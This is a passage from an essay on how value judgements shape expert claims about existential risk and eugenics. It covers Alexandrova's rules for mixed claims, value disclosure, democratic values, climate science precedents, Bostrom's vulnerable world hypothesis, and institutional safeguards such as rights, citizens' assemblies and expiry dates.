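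In practice, her separate analyses would look much like the scientific half of Cremer and Kemp's scheme. But somebody would have used their own values to choose which events to analyse, and readers would need to know that too.

### Alexandrova's three rules

The philosopher Alexandrova argues in *Can the science of well-being be objective?* that scientists should keep making mixed claims, such as "long commutes reduce well-being", but follow rules to prevent two mistakes. The first, inattention, is failing to notice a value judgement. She gives the example of a British Treasury economist who told a colleague that "cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means", as if there were no other way to evaluate a policy. The second, imposition, is studying people by a standard they have good reason to reject.

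Her first rule is to uncover the value assumptions in methods and measures. Sometimes a sentence is enough, such as "we assume that well-being consists of having more positive than negative emotions". It can also take a lot of work, for example when researchers have measured children's well-being with an index that includes infant mortality, vaccination and school attendance, without saying what a child's well-being is.

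The second rule is to check whether the result holds under the rival assumptions. A 2010 study by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that a high income improved people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. Whether a high income makes people better off therefore depends on which of the two a researcher counts as well-being.

The third rule is to consult the people concerned when a result depends on disputed values. Between 2010 and 2012, Britain's Office for National Statistics asked the public which topics a measure of national well-being should cover, and whether it had struck the right balance between objective and subjective items. The final measure included life satisfaction as well as life expectancy. Alexandrova proposes bringing together scholars with rival views, the researchers who collect the data, the officials who will use it, and a representative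 sample of the people it is likely to affect.

These rules would have been awkward for Charles Clarke, who treated a test score under 70 as a sign of low hereditary intelligence. The first would have required him to say what he meant by intelligence. Barker argues in his essay for the Eugenics Archive that scientists who make the values in such a concept explicit are more likely to choose appropriate values. The second would have required Clarke to ask whether his patients would still rank lowest if he valued other abilities. The third would have helped most, since his patients could have told him how much they wanted children. But he might well have refused to consult them, because the diagnosis implied that they couldn't judge their own interests.

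Bostrom's report that experts typically put existential risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent needs the same treatment. Readers would have to know which outcomes each expert included, and whether the figure would change much if stagnation, for example, didn't count. Consulting the people concerned is harder, because they include everyone alive and many who don't exist yet. Alexandrova concedes that even for one country's statistics, consultation is expensive, difficult to arrange and might not produce anything useful.

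### Is it enough to disclose values?

Disclosure takes far fewer resources than consultation. Elliott, in *Managing value‐laden judgements in regulatory science and risk assessment*, recommends transparency as one of three rules of thumb, along with representativeness and engagement. Scientists should be clear enough about their data, methods, models and assumptions for others to see how values influenced the work. Ideally, readers could also tell how the results would have differed if the scientists had made other judgements. Elliott and Resnik (2014), in *Science, Policy, and the Transparency of Values*, argued for disclosure during a dispute over European policy on chemicals that disrupt hormones. They said that policy-relevant research cannot realistically be free of value judgements, since scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough.

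Some scientists may worry that readers will trust them less if they disclose their values. Elliott and three colleagues tested this by asking people to rate a scientist's honesty, competence and other qualities. Nautilus' *Should Scientists Publish Their Personal Biases?* reports that disclosure didn't make the scientist more credible and sometimes made them less so. Hicks and Lobato repeated the experiment and found no evidence that disclosure reduced trust. Their participants may even have put more trust in a scientist who disclosed valuing public health. The fear of losing trust is therefore a weak reason for scientists not to disclose their values.

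Schroeder raises a better objection in *Democratic Values*, pointing out that disclosure helps only if readers can work out what difference a judgement made. That is easy when a researcher counts non-consensual kissing as sexual assault and gives the number of cases, because a reader who disagrees can subtract them. When the judgement is part of a complicated statistical model, working out its effect is nearly impossible, and disclosure "doesn't amount to much more than a warning". Schroeder compares this with conflicts of interest in medicine, where some schools and journals have begun to ban serious conflicts because readers couldn't tell how a disclosed one had affected a study.

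Disclosing the value judgement works in Bostrom's 2013 argument about future lives, because a reader who counts only people alive today can redo his sum. Readers cannot do this with Ord's one-in-six estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century, because it rests on his overall judgement rather than a formula.

Goddard disclosed more than his readers might have expected, including how many relatives he couldn't classify. But readers couldn't check his classifications of the others without knowing how the fieldworker had reached each diagnosis. *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency* describes Elliott's eight dimensions of transparency, one of which is who receives the information. Goddard got this dimension wrong because he addressed his main warning to scientists rather than the general public.

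### Using the public's values

Schroeder proposes that scientists base their main results on democratic values, meaning the values of the public or its representatives. They could then publish a clearly labelled alternative analysis that uses other values, such as their own. Surveys, referendums or organised public discussions could establish the public's values, and if opinion fell into two camps, scientists might use two sets of values. Schroeder would usually have scientific societies identify the values, so that all research teams in a field used the same ones.

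Readers would then need to know only that a study was competent, not how its authors felt about every choice in it. An environmentalist and an industrialist who both did good work should reach the same main result. Schroeder admits that this would serve people with unusual values less well. Someone who is exceptionally cautious about health can accept that the government should allow a pesticide that passes a test based on most people's attitude to risk, but still want a stricter test before using it in the garden.

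Public values would have been a poor safeguard against eugenics. The Manchester and Salford trades council petitioned for the detention of the feeble-minded, and Virginia's legislature passed its 1924 sterilisation law almost unanimously. A scientist who followed public opinion in either place might have given these policies more support.

The public's values about existential risk are hard to determine. The answers in Schubert and colleagues' surveys changed greatly with the wording, so a society of risk researchers could justify giving future generations either modest or enormous weight by choosing which question to ask. The society would also have to decide whose opinions to collect. Schroeder's proposal is for domestic issues and leaves open who the relevant public is when the research concerns several countries.

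### Climate science as a precedent

Climate scientists have dealt with a similar problem for decades. In the 1992 United Nations climate convention, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate system but didn't specify how much warming was dangerous. In its 2001 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews research for governments, said that science could provide evidence for deciding what was dangerous, but that the decision involved value judgements, which people would have to make through a political process.

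The IPCC therefore set out five "reasons for concern" rather than naming a dangerous temperature. These were damage to unique ecosystems and communities, extreme weather, the uneven distribution of harm, total damage, and sudden large-scale changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet. A diagram gave each reason its own bar, which changed from white through yellow to red as the temperature rose, so someone who cared most about coral reefs could look at a different bar from someone who cared most about the world economy. Governments chose the limits themselves in the 2015 Paris Agreement, which aims to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. In 2018 the IPCC reported how the effects of 1.5°C and 2°C of warming would differ.

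Some critics thought the diagram was still too subjective, because experts had to judge where yellow became red. The IPCC left an updated version out of its 2007 report, and a group of scientists published it separately in 2009.

Other critics object to value judgements that are harder to see. Schroeder notes that the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus gave very different estimates of the social cost of carbon, largely because they valued the future differently relative to the present. Economists express this valuation as a discount rate, the percentage by which they reduce the value of a benefit or loss for each year of delay. At 1 per cent a year, damage of $1 million a century from now counts as about $370,000 today. At 5 per cent, it counts as about $7,600. A politician who sees only the final cost per tonne of carbon dioxide may not realise how much it depends on the discount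 rate.

Existential risk researchers could copy the separate bars, but they have no measurement comparable to temperature. People who disagree about what is dangerous can still agree on how much the world has warmed, whereas no instrument measures how much of humanity's future remains. Governments also haven't taken on deciding which futures count as catastrophes, so whoever writes the report still decides.

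Reporting outcomes separately would have made only a small difference to the American immigration debate. Laughlin's separate figures for insanity helped H. S. Jennings criticise his conclusions, but Congress passed the restrictions anyway.

### One forecast, several totals

Researchers can also report one result under several value systems. Schroeder gives the example of the 1996 Global Burden of Disease Study, which compared how much health people around the world lost to different conditions. The study discounted future losses and gave extra weight to losses in the middle years of life. Psychiatric conditions accounted for 10.5 per cent of the total burden with both adjustments and 5.6 per cent with neither.

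The study reported both figures, but its summary highlighted the higher one as a startling finding and didn't mention how much it depended on the adjustments. It would have been more useful to give the lower figure beside it. Schroeder has found more than ten value choices that noticeably affected the study's results. Even ten choices with only two options each would produce 1,024 versions of the results, so researchers have to pick out the few choices that matter most.

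For existential risk, one of the most important choices is which outcomes count. In an invented example, researchers agree on the probabilities of four separate outcomes this century: 2 per cent for human extinction with no successors, 3 per cent for a lasting world dictatorship, 6 per cent for permanent technological stagnation in a comfortable society, and 4 per cent for replacement by AI, in which human beings die out but AI systems carry on. They also agree that a permanent ban on advanced AI would lower the probability of extinction to 1 per cent and of replacement by AI to 0, raise that of stagnation to 12 per cent, and leave that of dictatorship at 3 per cent.

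| What a reader cares about | Extinction | Dictatorship | Stagnation | Replacement by AI | Total risk | Total with the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival of intelligence in any form | Counts | – | – | – | 2% | 1% |
| Survival of the human species | Counts | – | – | Counts | 6% | 1% |
| Human survival and freedom | Counts | Counts | – | Counts | 9% | 4% |
| Freedom and technological progress | Counts | Counts | Counts | – | 11% | 16% |
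| Avoiding all four outcomes | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts | 15% | 16% |

The totals range from 2 to 15 per cent even though all five readers agree on every probability. The ban lowers the total for the first three readers and raises it for the other two. The claim "a ban would reduce existential risk" therefore fails Alexandrova's second rule, while "a ban would reduce the chance of human extinction" passes it. If a newspaper reported only the 9 or only the 11 per cent figure, the public would be similarly alarmed in either case and would not learn that the two figures support opposite policies.

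Each row is a conditional statement of how high the risk is if certain outcomes count. The philosopher Ernest Nagel held that social scientists could in principle stay neutral between moral ideals by reporting how far something meets a given standard without endorsing the standard. Alexandrova objects that scientists must still choose which standards to include, and that value judgements keep coming up throughout a study. She also thinks research teaches scientists something about values. For example, psychologists who have seen what institutions do to orphans have good reason to include close attachment in their idea of a child's well-being.

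Peters (2020) defends the conditional form in *Values in science*. Scientists can choose a standard because many people hold it, or because nobody has studied it yet, without endorsing it. They can also report how many people accept each standard. If scientists have learned something about values, philosophers and elected officials can consider it when they set the standards.

Peters is right that the conditional form doesn't waste what scientists know, and a column giving each row's share of public support would improve the table. But Alexandrova's point about judgements throughout a study also applies to the probabilities, so the table shows the largest choices but leaves out many smaller ones. To estimate a 3 per cent chance of a lasting dictatorship, the researchers had to decide whether a regime that fell after 300 years would count, and how much freedom its subjects could have before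 it stopped being a dictatorship.

Eugenicists could have used the same format. Schiller and Fisher defined "desirable" people differently, disagreeing over skilled workers. If a report had given the birth rate of "desirable" people under both definitions, readers would have seen that part of the supposed decline depended on the definition chosen. But both men would have classed the poorest families as undesirable, so neither figure would have counted those families' children equally.

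### When experts and the public share a prejudice

Disclosing value judgements doesn't help when experts and their audience share a prejudice, which is the main limit of all these methods. H. G. Wells disputed Galton's list of good qualities but still supported eugenics. If Davenport had stated that his study treated the children of poor and disabled people as a loss to the nation, many of his readers would probably have taken it as common sense.

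Schroeder suggests a partial remedy in *The Limits of Democratizing Science*. Suppose the public wants researchers on a drug's side effects to question black patients' reports of pain but accept white patients' reports. Scientists should refuse, and can do so democratically. A majority has authority only because citizens are equals, so it can't use that authority to treat some of them as inferior. The same applies to values that demean women or disabled people. But scientists may not overrule the public just because they think it is badly wrong. If the public cared little about animals, a scientist committed to democratic values would have to work with that view, because it doesn't conflict with equality among citizens.

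Under this rule, no majority could have authorised Clarke to give his patients' wish for children less weight than other people's. But somebody has to apply the rule, and Schroeder doesn't want to leave this to individual scientists, because they disagree about which judgements are racist or sexist. A professional body would have been little better in Clarke's time, when eugenics was central to medical science and the body's members would have largely shared his opinions.

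People who draw up a table of risks have the same difficulty. The table in the invented example includes its four outcomes because writers on the long-term future already argue about them. It has no column for a prosperous future in which people still raise and kill enormous numbers of animals, although Greaves cites philosophers who think the harm humans do to other species might outweigh the value of human survival.

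Some of the objections eugenicists overlooked came from people they had left out of their calculations. In a letter to Albert Priddy, George Mallory disputed the judgement of worth behind Priddy's diagnoses, but Priddy did not have to consider his objection.

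## Which institutional safeguards would protect people from mistaken long-term claims?

George Mallory's letter didn't change Albert Priddy's mind, but the family went to court and got Nannie out of the Colony without Priddy having to admit he was wrong about her. Safeguards that work without the expert's agreement matter most when experts are confident, because confident experts see little reason to restrain themselves.

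### Rights after eugenics

Fifteen years after Buck v. Bell, the Supreme Court heard the case of Jack Skinner, an Oklahoma prisoner with one conviction for stealing chickens and two for armed robbery. ABA Journal's *June 1, 1942* describes how Oklahoma's governor had promoted a law to sterilise "habitual criminals", people with three convictions for serious crimes "involving moral turpitude". Skinner got a jury trial, but the judge told the jury to decide only whether a vasectomy would harm his general health, so nobody had to show that he could pass on a criminal tendency.

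In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Skinner, though for different reasons. In the main opinion, Justice William Douglas objected that Oklahoma's sterilisation law treated similar offenders unequally. A stranger who stole more than $20 from a till could face sterilisation after a third conviction, but a clerk who took the same sum was an embezzler and could not. Courts usually let legislatures draw such lines, but Douglas held that sterilisation laws needed "strict scrutiny" because having children was "one of the basic civil rights of man" and the operation did irreparable harm.

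Chief Justice Harlan Stone thought the real fault was denying Skinner a chance to show that his criminal tendencies were not hereditary. Stone still accepted that a state could sterilise someone after a proper inquiry. Justice Robert Jackson agreed with both objections. He added that there were limits to the biological experiments a majority could conduct at the expense of "the dignity and personality and natural powers of a minority", but he didn't say what the limits were.

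These safeguards might not have saved Carrie Buck. Douglas distinguished her case from Skinner's because Virginia's patients could go home after surgery and make room for others. She had also had the kind of hearing Stone wanted, but her lawyer was working for the other side.

The best-known rules on medical consent came from the 1947 trial of Nazi doctors and officials at Nuremberg. American judges convicted sixteen defendants, some of them over experiments that used X-rays and drugs to find quick methods of mass sterilisation. The judgment contained ten rules, the Nuremberg Code, the first of which makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The subject must also be free to stop, and the experimenter must avoid unnecessary suffering. But the judges wrote these rules for experiments, so they do not cover sterilisations ordered under eugenic laws, such as those in Virginia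 and the hundreds of thousands that German courts ordered under the 1933 law.

The Belmont Report of 1979 has the same gap. An American national commission wrote it after journalists revealed that government doctors had studied hundreds of black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, for forty years without treating them. It sets out three principles for research. Respect for persons requires informed consent, and extra protection for people who are less able to decide for themselves. Beneficence requires researchers to weigh the risks against the benefits. Justice forbids them to choose subjects merely because they are poor, confined or easy to control. This last principle describes what was wrong with Priddy's choice of patients, but he would have replied that he was applying established science. As experts become more confident, their policies look less like research, so these rules give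 people less protection.

The United Nations disability convention of 2006 comes closest to forbidding Virginia's sterilisations. It recognises disabled people's right to decide how many children to have, and to "retain their fertility on an equal basis with others". Governments must treat disabled people as legally capable of making decisions, with support if they need it, and consult them about laws that affect them. These duties don't depend on whether a condition is hereditary, so better genetic evidence would not have justified Priddy's programme under the convention.

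However, the convention binds only countries that ratify it, and a 2012 vote in the United States Senate fell short of the two-thirds majority needed. Australia ratified it in 2008, yet courts and tribunals there could still authorise the sterilisation of people they judged unable to consent. The convention also wouldn't have helped Skinner, because Oklahoma wanted to sterilise him for his crimes, not for a disability.

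### Reviewers and funders

Carrie Buck's case went before the Colony's board and three courts, but none of these reviewers heard her side. The British government's sterilisation committee had a similar weakness, since it included allies of the Eugenics Society. The scientists the Carnegie Institution sent to the Eugenics Record Office in 1935 had less reason to defend the office, and they found its records of little use.

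In most countries, every institution that does research on people must have an ethics committee to approve the research in advance and monitor it, as Nicol, Niemeyer and colleagues (2023) explain in *Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy*. They also describe the case of the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that he had edited human embryos. Three children were born from these embryos, and he went to prison for breaking the rules. The punishment may deter other scientists, but it came after he had made a change that the children could pass on to their descendants.

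Reviewers can also depend on the same money as the people they review. Cremer and Kemp calculated that by December 2021 a single foundation, Open Philanthropy, had given about $196 million for work on risks from AI and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. A researcher who doubts the foundation's priorities may have few other places to apply. More funders would help only if their aims differed. The Eugenics Record Office had two rich backers in succession, and for many years both supported its aims. The Eugenics Society helped pay for the 1947 Scottish survey, but its money did little harm because other people ran the survey and published the result, which contradicted the society's forecast of falling intelligence.

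### Cremer and Kemp's case for democracy

Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to examine policies against existential risk, and ordinary citizens to approve them before governments act. They give three reasons. First, the future of the species is a shared project, so nobody should exclude most people's views without a compelling argument. Second, a diverse public will make fewer mistakes than a small group of experts. Third, voters are a fail-safe, because they are unlikely to accept a plan that sacrifices a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a distant utopia.

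The claim about mistakes relies on the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who argues that nobody can predict which problems a country will face, so nobody can choose in advance the experts whose way of thinking will be needed. She argues that it is safer to include everyone on equal terms, let them deliberate and then take a majority vote. Her argument relies on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability".

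*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) illustrates the theorem with a problem that has four possible solutions, worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Each of three solvers takes a starting solution and either improves it or gets stuck.

| Starting solution | Solver A reaches | Solver B reaches | Solver C reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
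| 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A is the best solver, but A gets stuck at 0.5, and so would a team of people who think exactly like A. If A and B take turns, A moves from 0.25 to 0.5, B moves to 0.75, and A finishes at 1. B and C, the two weaker solvers, average 0.81 together and beat A alone, but without A they can never improve on 0.75.

Romaniega mainly objects that Hong and Page assume most of what they prove. They assume that the best solver sometimes fails, that copies of this solver add nothing, and that for every imperfect solution somebody in the wider pool can improve it. A large enough random group then contains all the solvers it needs, usually including the best one, and must succeed. The theorem therefore doesn't show that twenty random applicants would beat the twenty with the highest test scores, although Page has presented it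 that way. Romaniega changes the assumptions to prove an opposite theorem, "ability trumps diversity", and says that it has no social content either.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson had earlier called Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed". A reply, *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, says that Thompson misunderstands how social scientists use mathematics, though it finds value in her discussion of random selection. It also defends the theorem's validity, but a valid theorem does not necessarily show how to run a country.

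Two of the theorem's assumptions are especially doubtful for claims about the long-term future. The first is that all the solvers agree on how good each solution is. A and B both prefer 0.75 to 0.5, but people who disagree about a world of farming and simple crafts would put different numbers in the table. The second is that the solvers never make a solution worse. Members of a real committee can talk one another into a worse policy, particularly if they share a prejudice. Cremer and Kemp's other two reasons don't depend on the theorem and are stronger without it.

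### When majorities are wrong or voters don't exist yet

Elected legislatures passed the sterilisation laws, which is the most serious objection to relying on democracy. Cremer and Kemp's fail-safe works when voters fear that they could be among the victims. They cite evidence that democracies prevent famines and fight fewer wars, but famine and war threaten many voters. Sterilisation threatened a small group that most voters did not expect to join. Virginia's legislators could vote for it at little risk to themselves, while British politicians had to consider Labour and Catholic voters.

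Random selection doesn't solve this problem by itself. If a group makes up 1 per cent of the population, a randomly chosen assembly of 100 people has a 37 per cent chance of including none of its members. In *Toward a Global Deliberative System for Genome Editing*, Dryzek (2025) recommends deliberately including more people with marginal views. That would have put the patients' case to Virginia's legislators, but the patients would still have lost the vote. They needed a right that the majority couldn't vote away, so democratic judgement can't replace the protections that Jackson hinted at in Skinner's case.

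Future people are in an even weaker position, since they can't vote, protest or write to a superintendent. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who can advise public bodies and review their decisions but can't overrule them. A commissioner can reasonably assume that future people will want clean water and a working government, but would have much more trouble knowing whether they would want to be posthuman.

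The limited powers of representatives for future generations are sensible, because eugenicists such as Leonard Darwin and Julian Huxley also claimed to act for future generations. A representative who could override living people's rights could have used that power to support eugenics.

### What citizens' assemblies have achieved

Organisers of a citizens' assembly usually choose members by lot, give them balanced evidence, and have them discuss it over several sessions before they make recommendations. In France, 150 people met between October 2019 and June 2020 to propose ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, while respecting social justice. According to LSE's *Policy impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, the government implemented 20 per cent of the assembly's recommendations and another 51 per cent in a modified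 form. It was more willing to adopt incentives than regulations.

France's result may be unusually good. Pfeffer's *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?* (2026) includes a study whose title says that assemblies can lead to more ambitious climate policy, "but it's been rare". KNOCA, a network of officials, researchers and activists who work on climate assemblies, finds that citizens can agree on robust recommendations about complicated policies. Whether governments follow them is less certain. World Resources Institute's *Citizens' Assemblies and the Climate Emergency* attributes the mixed results partly to difficulties inherent in climate action. It also finds that early political and design decisions shape what an assembly achieves, and identifies advantages in making assemblies a regular part of government. CAST's *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy*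 (2025) concludes that nobody fully understands the effects of assemblies yet.

Most of this evidence concerns whether assemblies can persuade a government to do more, but protecting people from mistaken long-term claims would sometimes require persuading it to do less, which climate assemblies have hardly tested.

A British jury on editing human embryos dealt with a question much closer to eugenics. Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2022) describes how 21 people with personal experience of genetic disease met for four days near Cambridge to discuss whether there were any circumstances in which the government should consider changing the law to allow editing for serious genetic conditions. The organisers recruited through patient groups and deliberately chose more women, more people from ethnic minorities and more people who had considered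 embryo testing than a random draw would have.

The jurors voted 17 to 4 that the government should consider a change, and made fifteen recommendations. They said editing should be available only when there is no alternative, and never for enhancement. Parents should be able to refuse it without disadvantage to themselves or their children, and should have fair information about what living with a condition is like. Some jurors could not support editing at all while disabled people faced so much inequality. Eugenic laws contained no comparable safeguards.

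In their independent evaluation, *UK Citizens' Jury on Human Embryo Editing Evaluation Report*, Curato, Parry and van Dijk (2023) instead write that all the jurors thought the government should consider debating a change, though a minority thought the time wasn't right. Considering a debate is a weaker step than considering a new law, so a politician could quote whichever version better suited their position.

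Curato and colleagues also asked whose voices were missing. Some jurors named people with intellectual disabilities and people who had been visibly disabled since childhood. Eugenicists had most wanted to prevent similar groups from having children. Jurors from ethnic minorities raised unequal access to health care, but this got little attention at the tables until the final recommendations. The evaluators add that some jurors chose not to disclose their condition, so the others may have been mistaken about who was missing.

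The organisers told the jury to assume that editing would one day be completely accurate. This left more time for ethics, but it meant the jury did not have to consider what to do when experts may be mistaken. An assembly on existential risk would have to consider this. Dryzek, Nicol and colleagues (2020) proposed a global assembly on genome editing, with an advisory committee drawn from different interests and fields to keep the information balanced. Such a committee would have even more influence over an assembly on extinction, because members would have no personal experience to weigh against the experts' estimates.

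### Emergency powers and the vulnerable world

Measures against a threat can do serious harm, a danger that Cremer and Kemp call response risk. One of their examples is a plan to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war stopped the spraying, the warming it had masked would occur very quickly.

Cremer and Kemp worry most about emergency powers. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it became a basis for much wider surveillance. The threat of sudden nuclear war led the country to give the president sole authority to launch its nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments had more emergency powers available, even after the researchers allowed for the severity of the disaster. Countries with strong emergency powers may differ in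 other ways that cause deaths, so the study is suggestive at best, but it doesn't support the idea that greater powers make people safer.

Cremer and Kemp's main example from existential risk research is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, in which Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has not drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will produce a set of capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and making states cooperate.

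Bostrom considers a scenario in which anyone can build a nuclear bomb from common materials. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. Making people kinder would not help enough, because halving that number might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He therefore describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software flags suspicious behaviour to an officer, who can send the police or a drone. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of the world's income.

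Bostrom also expects that after the loss of a few cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A very accurate system could produce that ratio. If it caught all 8,000 plotters and wrongly flagged only 1 innocent person in 10,000, it would flag about 800,000 innocent people. Like Emma Wolverton at Vineland, each of them would have to try to disprove a prediction about something they hadn't done.

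Cremer and Kemp describe surveillance as Bostrom's preferred solution and fear that an aspiring dictator could use his argument. The first point is too strong, because Bostrom writes that he offers no overall judgement and warns that surveillance could protect despots and help an intolerant majority crush unpopular ways of life. But he acknowledges that he says "almost nothing" about the downsides, and the article's list of policy implications includes worldwide surveillance, so an official in a hurry could easily read the list and miss the warnings.

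He says these powers need only suppress activities that a very large majority strongly condemns. That limit would protect most dissent in a tolerant country, but it would have protected much less in a place where a large majority condemned unmarried mothers.

Other critics question whether the policing would be necessary or effective. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a forum post, argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp find little evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They also point out that the governments and large companies that would control the surveillance build most of the dangerous technologies. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, suggests that oppression turns some people into the attackers that surveillance is meant to stop. His main example is a character in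 a novel, so this is still a hypothesis to test.

Ćirković would prefer to map possible technologies and find the dangerous ones before anybody builds them. Bostrom agrees that some research is better left undone, such as work on cheaper ways to enrich uranium with lasers, but doubts that the world could give up technological development in general. Cremer and Kemp reply that states have shown restraint before. After the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War, a 1976 convention banned the hostile use of weather modification, and research on it seems to have declined.

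### The danger of acting too late

Safeguards take time, and some threats might not allow it. Bostrom imagines a laboratory publishing a result one week and a blogger explaining the next week how anyone could use it for mass murder. Governments might then have hours or days to respond, while a surveillance system would take years to build. Agreement between countries can take even longer. The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, but after decades of talks they had made only limited progress on disarmament. An assembly that met for nine months would be too slow to help in an emergency like the one Bostrom imagines, though it could help to decide beforehand what governments may do in one.

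Whether delay is dangerous depends on how easily people could reverse each kind of mistake.

| Policy | If people act and the warning is false | If nobody acts and the warning is true |
|---|---|---|
| Sterilisation to prevent a fall in intelligence | The patients permanently lose the chance to have children | Scores fall slowly, and later generations can respond |
| Telescopes to find dangerous asteroids | Taxpayers lose some money | An impact could kill billions |
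| A two-year pause on a risky technology | People lose two years of its benefits, and some may die for lack of them | The damage could be permanent |
| Worldwide surveillance | Rulers may refuse to give it up | A small group could kill millions |

Eugenicists had time to wait. Even if Cattell's forecast had been right, average IQ would have fallen by only a little over one point in the thirteen years before his second set of results. Those results showed that scores had risen, but the patients whom doctors had sterilised in the meantime could not get their fertility back. The decision to use asteroid telescopes without waiting is equally easy, since they hurt nobody and a missed asteroid could kill everyone.

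Surveillance is hard to judge because wrongly adopting it and wrongly rejecting it could both have lasting effects. Bostrom suggests building the system early and leaving it mostly unused until a threat appears, but he admits even this would make oppression more likely. The pause is easier to defend, provided it ends after two years unless new evidence justifies another.

Expiry dates are meant to make legislators reconsider a measure, and their record is mixed. Congress set sixteen of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, then made fourteen permanent in 2006 and renewed the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020. Frightened legislators can vote the same way again. An expiry date works better if the law also requires independent reviewers to publish, before the vote, what the measure has achieved and whom it has harmed.

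No single safeguard would have stopped eugenics everywhere, and each has a price.

| Safeguard | Historical failure it addresses | Evidence that it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual rights | Courts let Virginia sterilise Carrie Buck for the supposed good of society | Oklahoma could not sterilise Jack Skinner, but operations continued elsewhere for decades | A right may block a measure that would have saved many lives |
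| Independent review | Buck's lawyer and the British committee's chairman favoured sterilisation | Outside scientists exposed the Eugenics Record Office's poor data, 25 years after it opened | Delay, and the difficulty of finding reviewers with no stake in the result |
| Representation of those affected | No organised group spoke for Virginia's patients | Labour and Catholic opposition helped to defeat the British bill; embryo jurors demanded strict conditions | A few representatives may not speak for the whole group, and taking part can be distressing |
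| Citizen deliberation | Specialists and officials decided whose children were undesirable | France adopted 71 per cent of its assembly's proposals at least in part; little evidence on stopping harmful policies | Months of work, and organisers can influence the result through the question and the evidence |
| Varied funding | Two wealthy backers kept the Eugenics Record Office open for 29 years | Mostly indirect; even the Eugenics Society helped to fund a survey that contradicted it | Some duplicated work, and less money for any one project |
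| Reversible policies with expiry dates | Virginia kept its sterilisation law for fifty years | Mixed: most of the Patriot Act's temporary powers became permanent, but some lapsed | Protection may end too soon, and legislators must keep returning to the question |
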